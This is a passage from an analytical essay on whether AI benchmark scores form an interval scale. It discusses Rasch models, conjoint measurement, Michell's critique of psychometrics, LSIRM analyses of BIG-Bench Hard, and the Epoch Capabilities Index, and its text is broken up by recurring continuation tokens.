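If every question has four options, guessing makes the success rate of very weak AI models approach 25 per cent instead of zero. The Rasch formula then fails, but success still rises with θ − δ, so the order of the cells is still additive. If the number of options varies, as it does on BBH, the order may not be additive either. A weak AI model may do better on a hard question with two options than on an easy one with nineteen, while a strong model does better on the easy question.

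### Rasch as probabilistic conjoint measurement

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argued that the Rasch model is a practical form of conjoint measurement. The two factors are the person and the item, and the probability of a right answer orders the person-item pairs. The conjoint measurement axioms don't allow for error, but the Rasch model predicts probabilities, so researchers can use ordinary statistics to test whether noisy data fit it.

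They tried both approaches on two sets of data about people. One covered 490 released convicts, each scored on nine yes-or-no facts, such as having had a job and having no history of drug use. The other came from Rasch's own work and covered 1,094 Danish army recruits who took an intelligence test. Perline and colleagues couldn't ask a person the same question many times and get independent answers. They instead grouped people with the same total score and used the share of each group that passed an item as the probability for that cell. They then compared the Rasch estimates with those from a program that looks for whichever increasing transformation makes the table most nearly additive:

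| | Parole records | Army recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of abilities | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Misfit left after the best transformation (20% is poor) | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Violations of double cancellation, where a violation was possible | 24% | 11% |

The two methods gave almost the same abilities even for the parole records, which were far from additive, so agreement between them is not evidence of additivity.

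The parole records did little better than chance on double cancellation. Of the 42 orders of a three-by-three table counted earlier, 22 can test double cancellation in its demanding direction, and 6 of those 22 violate it, so the chance rate of violation is 27 per cent. The comparison with chance is rough because the records contain ties and some violations of independence. Perline and colleagues also cite experiments on hearing, where the violation rate was between 0.2 and 2.6 per cent.

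A general test of Rasch fit found no problem in the parole records. The fit statistic was 0.91, where 1 is the expected value and larger numbers mean a worse fit. But a more specific test found that six of the nine items differed in difficulty between low and high scorers.

The method is also partly circular. It groups people by total score and treats everyone in a group as equally able, which Perline and colleagues acknowledge is justified only by the Rasch model.

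### The Rasch paradox

Joel Michell objects that a good fit to the Rasch model doesn't show that ability has additive structure. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he describes each answer as the result of a person's ability plus a random error. The answer is right if the sum exceeds the item's difficulty. Without the error, a right answer would show that the ability exceeds the difficulty, but not by how much. All the information about distance comes from the assumed distribution of the errors.

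Suppose three AI models with abilities 0.5, 1 and 3 attempt an item of difficulty 0:

| Size of the random errors | Ability 0.5 | Ability 1 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Rasch model assumes | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| A quarter as large | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As random error in the responses shrinks, it becomes harder to estimate the size of the differences between AI models. Without any error, the table of AI models and items becomes a Guttman scale, which gives only their order. Michell called this the *Rasch paradox*, because removing error should improve a measurement.

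Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, quotes a reply by the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma, who argued that the Guttman model ignores the information in the distances between people and items. Heene answers that Sijtsma's argument assumes the distances exist, which is the point in dispute.

A perfect pair of scales always tips towards the heavier object, so it gives only the order of the weights. A slightly unreliable pair sometimes tips the wrong way, more often when two weights are close, so the frequency of these mistakes contains information about the difference in weight. Repairing the scales removes that information but doesn't change the weights. So the paradox doesn't show that there are no distances between abilities. But Heene is right that mistakes can reveal distances only if the distances exist. The mistakes must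 also depend on distance in the same way for every pair.

Michell also points out that data can fit the Rasch model even if no additive attribute produced them. Coin flips, for example, fit it with every ability equal to every difficulty. Test designers remove items that fit badly, which makes the remaining items fit better whatever they measure. Michell examined six textbooks on item response theory and found no mention that a model might fail to fit because the attribute isn't quantitative.

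Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defended the models by arguing that a theory of real answers has to deal with measurement error and that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Michell replied that scientists can test one part of a theory if they provisionally accept the other parts. Michell thought the cancellation axioms provide such a test because they can distinguish additive structure from mere order. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, still held that the paradox was genuine, but also that conjoint measurement has a significant role alongside item response models.

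Another objection, from the measurement theorist Andrew Kyngdon, is that the Rasch model doesn't represent a genuine empirical relational structure. The axioms apply to an observed order, but a tester sees only right and wrong answers, not the probabilities that the model orders. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agreed that fitting the model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation. But they rejected the claim that it never can, because the answer depends on what counts as an empirical structure, which they regard as an unsettled philosophical question.

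According to Heene, Kyngdon also pointed out that the Rasch model and a model with three parameters per item may both fit the same data. In that case, only the order of the estimated abilities is the same under both models, so a good fit may indicate only order.

### Testing cancellation with noisy answers

Statisticians can test cancellation without treating every reversed pair of cells as a violation. George Karabatsos developed a Bayesian method that estimates the success rates in a table, allowing only rates that satisfy the axioms. If the observed success rates are often far from these estimates, the axioms probably fail. Domingue's *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (2014) improved the method and tested it on simulated data.

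Its result is hard to interpret directly, because some violations occur by chance even when the Rasch model holds. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* therefore compares the rate of violations with the rate in data sets simulated on the assumption that the axioms hold. With 250 people, the test often missed violations built into the simulations. With 1,000 people, it worked quite consistently. An AI evaluation with 20 models would be far too small for this method, and closely related models would reduce the effective sample of a large leaderboard, as they do for Loevinger's H.

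Human testing shows why scale type matters. American school systems have judged teachers by their pupils' gains in test scores, which assumes that equal gains represent equal learning at every level. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, notes that this requires an additive conjoint structure of pupils and items, which researchers find hard to confirm. Domingue (2012), in a dissertation with the same title as the later paper, found that fitting the Rasch model to some data that violate it compresses the distances between people of low ability. But the resulting distortions were small in two simulations of how schools use test scores.

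Researchers can also test whether item difficulties are the same for different groups. Zeileis did this for a mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two groups, with 13 questions on the same topics but partly different wording or numbers. The test statistic was 265, and the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level was 21. Identifying the responsible questions was harder, because each group's scale has an arbitrary zero, and comparing the scales requires at least one question that was equally hard for both groups. When Zeileis assumed that question 1 was equally hard, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty. When he instead assumed this of question 10, which used the same template for both groups, only three seemed to differ.

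Evaluators comparing two families of AI models would also have to choose anchor items, and a benchmark item that one family had seen in training would be a bad anchor.

### Using the Rasch model to find faulty items

*Fantastic Bugs* uses the Rasch model as a standard for detecting mistakes in benchmarks. Like the common order that Hardy and colleagues assumed, the model implies that items can't be negatively correlated except by chance. Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average correlation with the other items, its correlation with the total score, and a coefficient from Mokken's theory. Human experts then reviewed the items with low or negative values.

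Truong and colleagues applied their method to language models' results on nine benchmarks, and up to 84 per cent of the items it flagged had evident flaws. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K items as invalid, and the team's measures found these items much faster than simpler statistics did. Faulty items can greatly affect rankings. Revising GSM8K moved the language model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second.

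This success is weak evidence for the Rasch model. The proofs that these correlations can't be negative assume only that answers are independent and that success rates rise with ability on every item. Mokken's monotone homogeneity model makes the same assumptions, and it supports an ordering of abilities without distances between them. The method would therefore find a wrong answer key equally well on a benchmark with no additive structure.

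The human review answers Michell's complaint about removing items that don't fit. If an expert finds that the answer key is wrong, the evaluator has a reason independent of the Rasch model to remove the item. However, even where the method was most precise, about one in six flagged items had no evident flaw. Removing those items too would improve the fit only by discarding evidence against the Rasch model.

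### Adding a distance between AI models and items

The Rasch model allows no AI model to have a special advantage on some of the items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, drop this restriction by placing AI models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ(a) − δ(x) − distance(a, x).

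An AI model therefore does better on items near it on the map than its ability alone would predict. This statistical model was fitted to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) items.

The map showed that items with the same correct answer often lay close together. The clearest case is a task called Web of Lies, which has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No":

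| | Answer is "Yes" | Answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| A version of calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

BgGPT scored as if it always answered "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma as if it always answered "No". Together they violate independence as completely as possible, because BgGPT leads on the items whose correct answer is "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma leads on the others.

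An increasing transformation of the success rates can remove some interactions in log-odds, but not a reversal like this one. However, the two AI models may be unusual, and the third model shows that it is possible to do well on both groups.

Similar biases can affect rankings. A small model based on Phi-3 and a larger one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same score (3,253 and 3,239 right answers), but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each AI model gained or lost because of which items it got right. Removing this effect from the scores moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median AI model moved 61 places.

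The pattern depends partly on how evaluators score the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 open-weight models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same prompt. One took the option label, such as "(B)", that the AI model rated most probable, and the other took the full option text that the model rated most probable. Items with the same correct answer were closer together on the map when the evaluator scored labels.

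Correcting for the effect statistically did not reproduce the ranking obtained by scoring the text of options shown without labels. With the smallest model left out, the correction lowered the correlation with that ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Adjusting the scores therefore can't replace a decision about how to test, though this result doesn't show which ranking is better.

The distances also improved prediction. Luo and colleagues took 100 AI models, hid about a tenth of the responses at a time, and predicted them. They started with a model that let each AI model do better or worse on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map raised the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the actual result from 70.2 to 71.7 per cent, and prediction improved in all ten trials. The AI models therefore differ in ways that neither a single ability nor these biases can explain.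 The gain is modest, and the test doesn't show how well the map would predict results for new AI models or new items.

### Scales built by people and by language models

If ratings formed an interval scale that didn't depend on the raters, scales built from two groups of raters would differ only in their unit and zero point. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared people with language models on a ten-question survey that measures how hateful an online comment is. The questions range from whether the comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

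The researchers used a Rasch model with extra terms. The log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the question's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that answer. A severe rater here needs more evidence before calling something hateful. The researchers fitted one scale to the ratings of 11,143 people and another to those of nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

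The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The milder questions, on respect, attack and insult, were spaced similarly on both scales, but the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. Two of the ten questions also swapped places.

A difference in random error can't explain this result. If the language models made fewer random errors than people, the Rasch paradox implies that every gap would be larger on their scale by the same factor. Only the gaps at the upper end were much larger, so the two scales aren't related by a change of unit and zero. Whether one comment is twice as far above a given question as another would therefore depend on who did the rating.

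Separate evidence suggests that language models answer surveys more regularly than people do. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) scored survey answers from language models on a Rasch scale fitted to people's answers. The infit statistic compares the variation in the answers with the variation that the Rasch model predicts. It averaged about 1.00 for people whose answers were not used to fit the scale and about 0.73 for the language models, whose answers varied less than predicted. Answers can therefore fail to fit the Rasch model because they contain too little error.

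Sachdeva and Boudol also found that agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that the rating scale works. The language models' ratings agreed fairly well on the question about violence, but the thresholds for its answers were out of order, so moving up to a stronger answer sometimes had a lower threshold than moving up to a weaker one.

### Observing the probabilities directly

Evaluators can rerun an AI model on the same item without it learning from earlier attempts, so they can estimate its probability of success on that item directly from the share of successes. Perline and colleagues couldn't do this with people. Evaluators also don't have to group AI models by total score, so the test doesn't assume the Rasch model in advance. Kyngdon's objection is much weaker here too, because evaluators can order the model-item pairs by how often the model succeeds.

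Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of *AI Measurement Science*, explains that the cancellation axioms can be tested in AI evaluation because the probabilities are observable. But nobody seems to have published such a test on a table of AI models and items.

Testing double cancellation would not be expensive for short questions. Running five AI models 1,000 times on each of five items would take 25,000 runs and give 100 three-by-three tables to check for violations. The standard error of the difference between two cells would be at most 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of more than about 4.4 points would be significant at the 5% level. Because the tables share cells, the evaluator would also need to simulate how many violations chance would produce.

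Choosing the items would be harder. When METR ran AI models repeatedly on software tasks, most sets of runs were all successes or all failures. With a table made up mostly of 0 and 100 per cent, an evaluator can test little more than whether the AI models and items form a Guttman scale. An informative test needs items on which all the AI models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so it would work best for models of similar ability. The evaluator should choose the items using one set of runs and test the axioms on another, because picking cells that look intermediate by chance would bias the result.

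Evaluators can also change the amount of random error in a language model's answers by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so an evaluator can produce the Rasch paradox deliberately. An evaluator could estimate abilities at two temperatures and compare the gaps between models. If the gaps at one temperature were a constant multiple of those at the other, that would be good evidence that they don't depend on the particular form of the random error. If their proportions changed, the gaps would depend on a setting the evaluator chose.

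Passing the cancellation test would not establish the Rasch formula, because any increasing function of ability minus difficulty also satisfies cancellation. The Rasch formula also predicts that the ratio of two AI models' odds of a correct answer is the same on every item, which evaluators could check with the same data. A pass would also apply only to the items in the table. For BBH as a whole, the results on Web of Lies already violate independence, so no additive scale can fit every AI model on that leaderboard.

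## The untested hypothesis that capability is a quantity

People often say that AI capability is rising steadily or that progress has sped up. These statements treat capability as a quantity, like length. The *quantity hypothesis* for an attribute is the empirical claim that it has additive structure, not just an order. Nobody seems to have run a cancellation test of this claim on AI models. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s, mostly in response to Joel Michell, about whether anyone has tested it for human abilities.

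### Michell's argument

Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, makes three claims about psychometrics, the part of psychology that tests abilities, attitudes and personality traits:

- Whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question.
- Psychometricians have assumed that abilities and similar attributes are quantities, without seriously testing the assumption.
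- They have adopted a definition of measurement that hides this gap.

Michell calls a science pathological when its practitioners both accept a hypothesis without a serious test and ignore or disguise the fact that they haven't tested it. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he says that psychometricians would escape the charge if they admitted that they were only assuming abilities to be quantities and that this still needed investigation.

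Length is additive, but kinship and grammar have structures that aren't, so Michell treats whether an attribute has additive structure as an empirical question. Scientists have to answer it before it makes sense to build a procedure that estimates the attribute's amount. In his account, psychometricians skipped this step. They could once have said that nobody knew how to look for additive structure in test results, but in 1964 Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement provided a way, and psychometrics courses and textbooks ignored it.

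Under Stevens's broad definition of measurement, anyone who counts correct answers has measured something, so the question of whether the attribute has additive structure never comes up. Stevens also drew on operationism, the doctrine that a concept means only the operations that specify it. On that view, intelligence is whatever an intelligence test measures. Michell thinks Stevens had an interest in avoiding the question of additive structure, since the Ferguson Committee had criticised his loudness scale.

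The charge of concealment is weaker against item response theory, because some of its leading users reject Stevens's definition, as Michell conceded in 2004. He instead criticizes them for leaving out the assumption that the trait is a quantity when they list their assumptions. Those lists usually include a single trait, independent answers and the shape of the curve relating the trait to the chance of success. The omission shows that they took quantity for granted, but it is weak evidence that they were hiding anything.

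### Inferring quantity from order

Michell uses the term *psychometricians' fallacy* for concluding that an attribute is a quantity because it has an order. Suppose four AI models rank W, X, Y, Z from weakest to strongest. The six pairs of models give six gaps in capability, and so 15 comparisons between gaps. The ranking settles the nine comparisons in which one gap lies inside the other. For example, the gap from W to Z must be larger than the gap from X to Y. The ranking doesn't settle the other six. The gap from W to Y would be larger than the gap from Y to Z if the models' capabilities were 1, 2, 3 and 4, but smaller if they were 1, 2, 3 and 10.

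*The psychometricians' fallacy* (Michell, 2009) shows that an attribute is a quantity if the gaps between its levels form a weak order that satisfies double cancellation, solvability and the Archimedean condition. Ranking the levels doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so an ordered attribute may or may not be a quantity.

An able person will do better on an easy item than a less able person on a hard one, whether or not ability is a quantity. As Michell points out, the informative comparisons are between an able person on a hard item and a less able person on an easy one. The three comparisons that ruled out additive scores for models a, b and c were all of this kind.

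### Whether all the gaps are of one kind

For some attributes, we may be able to rank the levels but not compare the sizes of the gaps between them. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that it gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" rather than a measurement of intelligence. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the phrase and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, interprets Binet as saying that levels of intelligence differ in kind, so they have an order but no distances between them.

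Michell calls such an attribute a *heterogeneous order* and takes a clear example from Immanuel Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run from most to least specific. The difference between humans and other primates is not the same kind of difference as that between primates and other mammals. Neither difference contains the other, so neither is larger.

Michell argues that mathematical ability is a heterogeneous order, because each harder problem calls for different knowledge and skills. Suppose the easiest of three problems needs fractions, the next also needs algebra, and the hardest needs calculus as well. He thinks the added algebra and the added calculus are not two amounts of the same thing. Answers to such problems could still form a Guttman scale or, if people make mistakes, fit an item response model.

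This is a stronger claim than that the quantity hypothesis is untested, and the argument for it has a gap. Michell accepts that ice, water and steam differ in kind although temperature is a quantity, because a substance's state also depends on its other properties. Someone who believes that mathematical ability is a quantity can make the same argument about fractions and algebra. *Causal Rasch models* makes a similar comparison between reading tests and thermometers in its reply to Michell.

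The comparison with temperature is limited because physicists have a theory of what temperature is, while nobody can say, as Michell notes, what would make one test item need exactly twice as much ability as another. This is a good reason to leave open whether ability is a quantity, but it doesn't justify Michell's later position that we should presume abilities are heterogeneous orders until someone shows otherwise.

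### What psychometricians answered

According to *What are we really measuring?*, psychologists have largely ignored Michell's critique rather than refuted it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who did respond, agreed with him about classical test theory, which treats each score as a true score plus error. No data could contradict that theory, because it defines the true score as a person's average over endless imagined repetitions of the test. But they defended item response theory because its models make testable predictions, and psychometricians reject the models when those predictions fail, as they often do.

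Michell answered that such failures don't test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative if nobody is prepared to give it up, as the textbooks' silence suggested. He had also put together a set of attitude statements whose meanings were ordered but not quantitative, and people's responses still fitted an item response model almost perfectly.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argued that an attribute can be a quantity even when the cancellation axioms fail. Suppose an item leads some of the most intelligent people to think of a more complicated answer than the one the tester had in mind. That item could then be harder than another item for them but easier for everyone else. The results would violate additivity, although intelligence might still be a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh therefore regard double cancellation as a useful check in special cases, not as a condition of measurement.

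The answers to Web of Lies rule out additive scores for every model and item in BBH, but they don't show that capability isn't a quantity. Someone who keeps the hypothesis after this failed test needs other evidence for it, and Michell's attitude statements show that a good fit is not enough.

Another answer is that test users don't need quantities. Sijtsma and colleagues, in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, point out that people often use test results for yes-or-no decisions or a coarse ordering. Michell agrees that most practical uses of test scores need only an order. The two sides therefore differ mainly over statements that go beyond order, such as the claim that one pupil gained twice as much as another. Even the order is an assumption, though. *Educational assessment without numbers* notes that psychometricians normally suppose that any two learners have a definite order of ability.

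The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts Michell's main criticism but finds his idea of measurement too narrow. Shalizi's review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology* gives the example of position in space, which takes three numbers. Sequencing a genome also looks like measurement, though it produces a string of letters. Capability could likewise have a definite structure that is richer than a ranking without being a single quantity.

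### The same charge against AI scores

Michell's critique is about psychological tests, but others have made similar criticisms of AI scores. *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Michell's challenge to psychometrics and applies it to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lizka (2026) reaches similar conclusions in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* without mentioning Michell, and warns that the post is unvetted and written without a real background in benchmarking or statistics.

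Epoch AI calculates the index with the two-parameter model, treating whole benchmarks as items. If C is an AI model's capability, and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and discrimination (or slope), the predicted result is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. Epoch then chooses a unit and a zero. According to *General capability*, GPT-5 scored 2.7 points under an early convention and scores 150 under the present one.

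Epoch AI says that absolute values on the index are meaningless but that the scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The formula can't establish this. If K stands for e^C and E for e^D, the formula becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + E^α),

and every predicted score stays the same. Models with C at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have K at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress in C is exponential progress in K. Calling the scale linear adds the same convention of subtraction as in the Rasch model.

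*General capability* adds that the distances depend on giving every benchmark a curve of the same shape, with only its position and steepness allowed to vary. If each benchmark could have any increasing curve, the results would give only an order, as in Mokken's models. The post concedes that a different standard curve would change the details of the index, but not its overall pattern.

AI evaluation therefore shares the untested assumption, but its researchers have been more open about it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, states that it assumes a model's accuracy rises roughly linearly with its capability because this is the simplest option. Epoch AI also warns that other things needn't be linear just because the index is. Admitting an assumption is much of what Michell asks for. Headlines tend to drop the qualification, as in a December 2025 title from Epoch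 AI's *Data Insights* saying that progress in AI capabilities has sped up.

### Speeding up and slowing down

Suppose the best AI model scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four equally spaced dates. The table also gives two increasing functions of these scores:

| | Score | Logarithm (base 2) | Square root of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Date 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Date 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
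| Date 4 | 8 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Gains | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.41, 0.32 |
| Progress | speeds up | is steady | slows down |

All three columns put the models in the same order. If we know only the order, we have no reason to prefer one column, and so no reason to say that progress is speeding up. On an interval scale, the claim would be true or false whatever unit and zero we chose, because changing them multiplies every gain by the same number.

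Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

An increasing function can remove such a change of pace. Suppose an index stands at 114, 122, 130, 145 and 160 in five successive years, so its pace rises from 8 points a year to 15. If we stretch the scale below 130 by a factor of 15/8, the values become 100, 115, 130, 145 and 160. The index now rises by 15 points every year, and the models are in the same order.

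However, the stretched scale has to change its spacing abruptly at 130, the level the best model had reached when the pace changed. A smooth function, such as a logarithm, bends the whole line but can't remove a sudden corner, so the pace just after the corner is still 15/8 times the pace just before it. Evidence of an abrupt speed-up therefore requires only that the index is a smooth function of capability around that level, which is a weaker assumption than an interval scale. A smooth function can remove a gradual speed-up. In practice the two kinds of speed-up are hard to tell apart, because few models set the record each year and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

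*General capability* gives a reason the spacing might have changed in 2024. Researchers released many new benchmarks around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones. Epoch's formula accounts for steeper slopes only if all the curves have the shape it assumes. If they don't, a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the pace of AI. The post calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

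Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the speed-up in the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and a benchmark called WeirdML. *General capability* reports that WeirdML didn't show it. Agreement among the other three is better evidence than one index alone, but the mathematics index shares some benchmarks with the main one. Lizka suspects that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth only about three independent observations.

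Evaluators also choose the scale before the test. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon to make progress roughly linear, since otherwise any steady doubling would count as acceleration. *General capability* argues against using the raw time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719, so on that scale one upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it. This makes the logarithm look more sensible, but the argument relies on our intuitions about the size of the gaps. If an evaluator chooses the logarithm because it makes the trend straight, the straight trend isn't evidence that capability rises steadily.

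### Justifying a scale by its predictions

Supporters of the index can say that it works. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes it as a good predictor of benchmark performance. The psychometrician Susan Embretson defended item response theory similarly. She accepted that most psychological attributes have no natural unit, but argued that when test results fit the Rasch model, equal intervals have a uniform meaning for the log-odds of solving items. Michell replied that usefulness alone isn't a reason to accept an empirical claim as true.

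Both can be right because they defend different claims. If Epoch's formula fits, a ten-point gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. An evaluator can check that, and can meaningfully say that the log-odds are rising faster than before, which is a claim about benchmark results. Good predictions don't show that ten points are the same amount of capability everywhere, because C and K predict exactly the same scores.

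Predictions about things other than benchmarks would do more to justify the spacing of an AI index. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ slightly on which temperature is halfway between two others. *General capability* notes that scientists settled the temperature scale by improving their theories and instruments together. An AI index would have a similar justification if the same spacing made several separate relations simple, such as if each ten-point gain saved programmers the same percentage of their time and also took the same increase in training compute. Users would then have a reason to treat the steps as equal for those purposes.

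Lizka is less wary of metrics with natural units, such as an agent's profits, the time people save by using AI, or METR's time horizon. Profits can be added, so we can meaningfully say that one agent earned twice as much as another. This doesn't make the first agent twice as capable, just as adding hours of work doesn't add the capabilities of the models that do it. But a buyer who cares about profits may not need to know anything about capability.

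### Claims that need only an order

Many useful statements about AI progress survive any increasing change to the scores:

| Claim | What it uses | Does it hold if scores are only ordinal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B | order | yes |
| A was the first model to reach a given score | order and dates | yes |
| One country's models are seven months behind another's | order and dates | yes |
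| The price of reaching a given score has halved | order and prices | yes |
| This release was a bigger advance than the last one | sizes of gaps | no |
| Progress has sped up | sizes of gaps | no, unless the change was abrupt and the scale is smooth |
| AI is halfway to human level | position between two points | no |

Epoch AI has reported that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. An evaluator can calculate such a lag by finding when an American model first reached each Chinese model's score. The lag is in months, which people can average, and squaring every score would not change it. But if a Chinese model's score falls between those of two American models and the evaluator estimates a date by drawing a straight line between them, the lag depends on the spacing of the scores.

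Order can also show whether a forecast was right. A straight line that starts at the 136.6 points OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year reaches about 167 in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The model's score would still be above this forecast after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. But someone who had drawn a straight line on a rescaled version would have made a different forecast, and might not have been surprised by the model's score.

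Lizka recommends recording milestones and putting sample outputs from old and new models side by side. If a model's score rose by 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, the model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one technique that solved 60 similar problems. The score alone can't show which happened, but a list of the newly solved problems would help.

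Lags and milestones still require that models can be ordered by capability. Lizka reports that one Gemini 3 model seemed to solve about 40 per cent of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20 per cent of its hardest tier, while another solved 60 per cent of the ordinary problems and 5 per cent of the hardest. Because the models' ranking reverses between the two sets, an evaluator who reports a lag in mathematics has to specify which problems it refers to.

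## Objections to the representational theory as a standard

Someone could accept that nobody has tested whether AI capability is a quantity and still think the test is unnecessary. Physicists and engineers measure very precisely without checking the representational theory's axioms. Frigerio, Giordani and Mari (2010), in *Outline of a general model of measurement*, report that the two general reference documents of metrology, the science of physical measurement, don't cite the theory. If the theory describes measurement badly, failing its axioms may not count against AI scores.

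### Representations are easy to find

Suppes and Zinnes pointed out that every finite set of objects with relations on it has some numerical representation, and that the usual ≥ is enough to represent a ranking without cycles. Frigerio and colleagues, citing a 1958 paper by Scott and Suppes, add that some numerical representation also exists for infinite sets with no more members than there are real numbers. They conclude that having a representation can't be enough to make something measurable.

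Even cyclic results have a numerical representation if any relation between numbers is allowed. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, we can assign the models 1, 2 and 3 and define a relation that holds only from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The numbers match the results exactly, but they are only new names for the models. To prevent this, measurement theorists choose the numerical relations, usually ≥ and +, before they examine the objects. A representation may then fail to exist, and finding one is more informative if many possible results would have ruled it out.

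If coin flips decided every head-to-head result, three models would avoid a cycle 75 per cent of the time, five models 12 per cent of the time, and ten models about once in ten million. The absence of a cycle among ten models is therefore strong evidence of an order, but it does not show which attribute the order reflects.

We learn little when data pass an easy test, but more when they fail it. The answers to Web of Lies violate independence, so no additive scale can fit every AI model that took it, whatever the questions are supposed to measure.

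### Exact axioms and imperfect observations

The axioms allow no error, and even physical comparisons violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such comparisons reveal only approximate equality, which isn't transitive. As with Luce's cups of coffee, each rod in a series can look equal to the next while the first and last visibly differ. Frigerio and colleagues add that hardly any real set of objects satisfies solvability, because each rod short enough to fit in a gap leaves a smaller gap that another rod must fit, and so on without end.

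Solvability is the easier problem because an additive representation can exist without it. Defenders can reply that the other axioms describe the attribute or the underlying probabilities, and that statisticians can test whether the observed violations exceed what chance would produce, as they do for cycles and cancellation. But those tests need a model of the errors, which the axioms don't provide. In *The Analytic Versus Representational Theory of Measurement*, Domotor and Batitsky (2008) prefer a framework that includes error, uncertainty and the interaction between instrument and object from the start.

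Errors in AI models' scores are also harder to average away than the usual theories of testing assume. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that these theories treat a person's errors as random and unrelated to ability. But an AI model's performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the preceding conversation, and most benchmarks word each question in only one way.

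Suppose that, averaged over all the ways people might word a question, model A solves it 70 per cent of the time and model B 60 per cent. On the benchmark's wording, A solves it only 55 per cent of the time, while B still solves it 60 per cent of the time. After 1,000 runs each, B's lead of 5 points is about 2.3 standard errors, and more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order. A cancellation test with thousands of runs per item would have the same weakness, because it would test the axioms only for those exact prompts. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing several wordings, but nobody knows the full range of natural ones.

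### Whether observation comes before theory

The representational theory starts from relations that people can observe before they have a theory of the attribute. Even comparisons of rods by length don't quite meet this condition. A one-metre steel rod that is 0.05 millimetres longer than an aluminium one at 20 degrees Celsius is about 0.06 millimetres shorter at 30 degrees, because aluminium expands more. To say which rod is longer, a physicist has to choose a reference temperature and correct the observations using a theory of thermal expansion.

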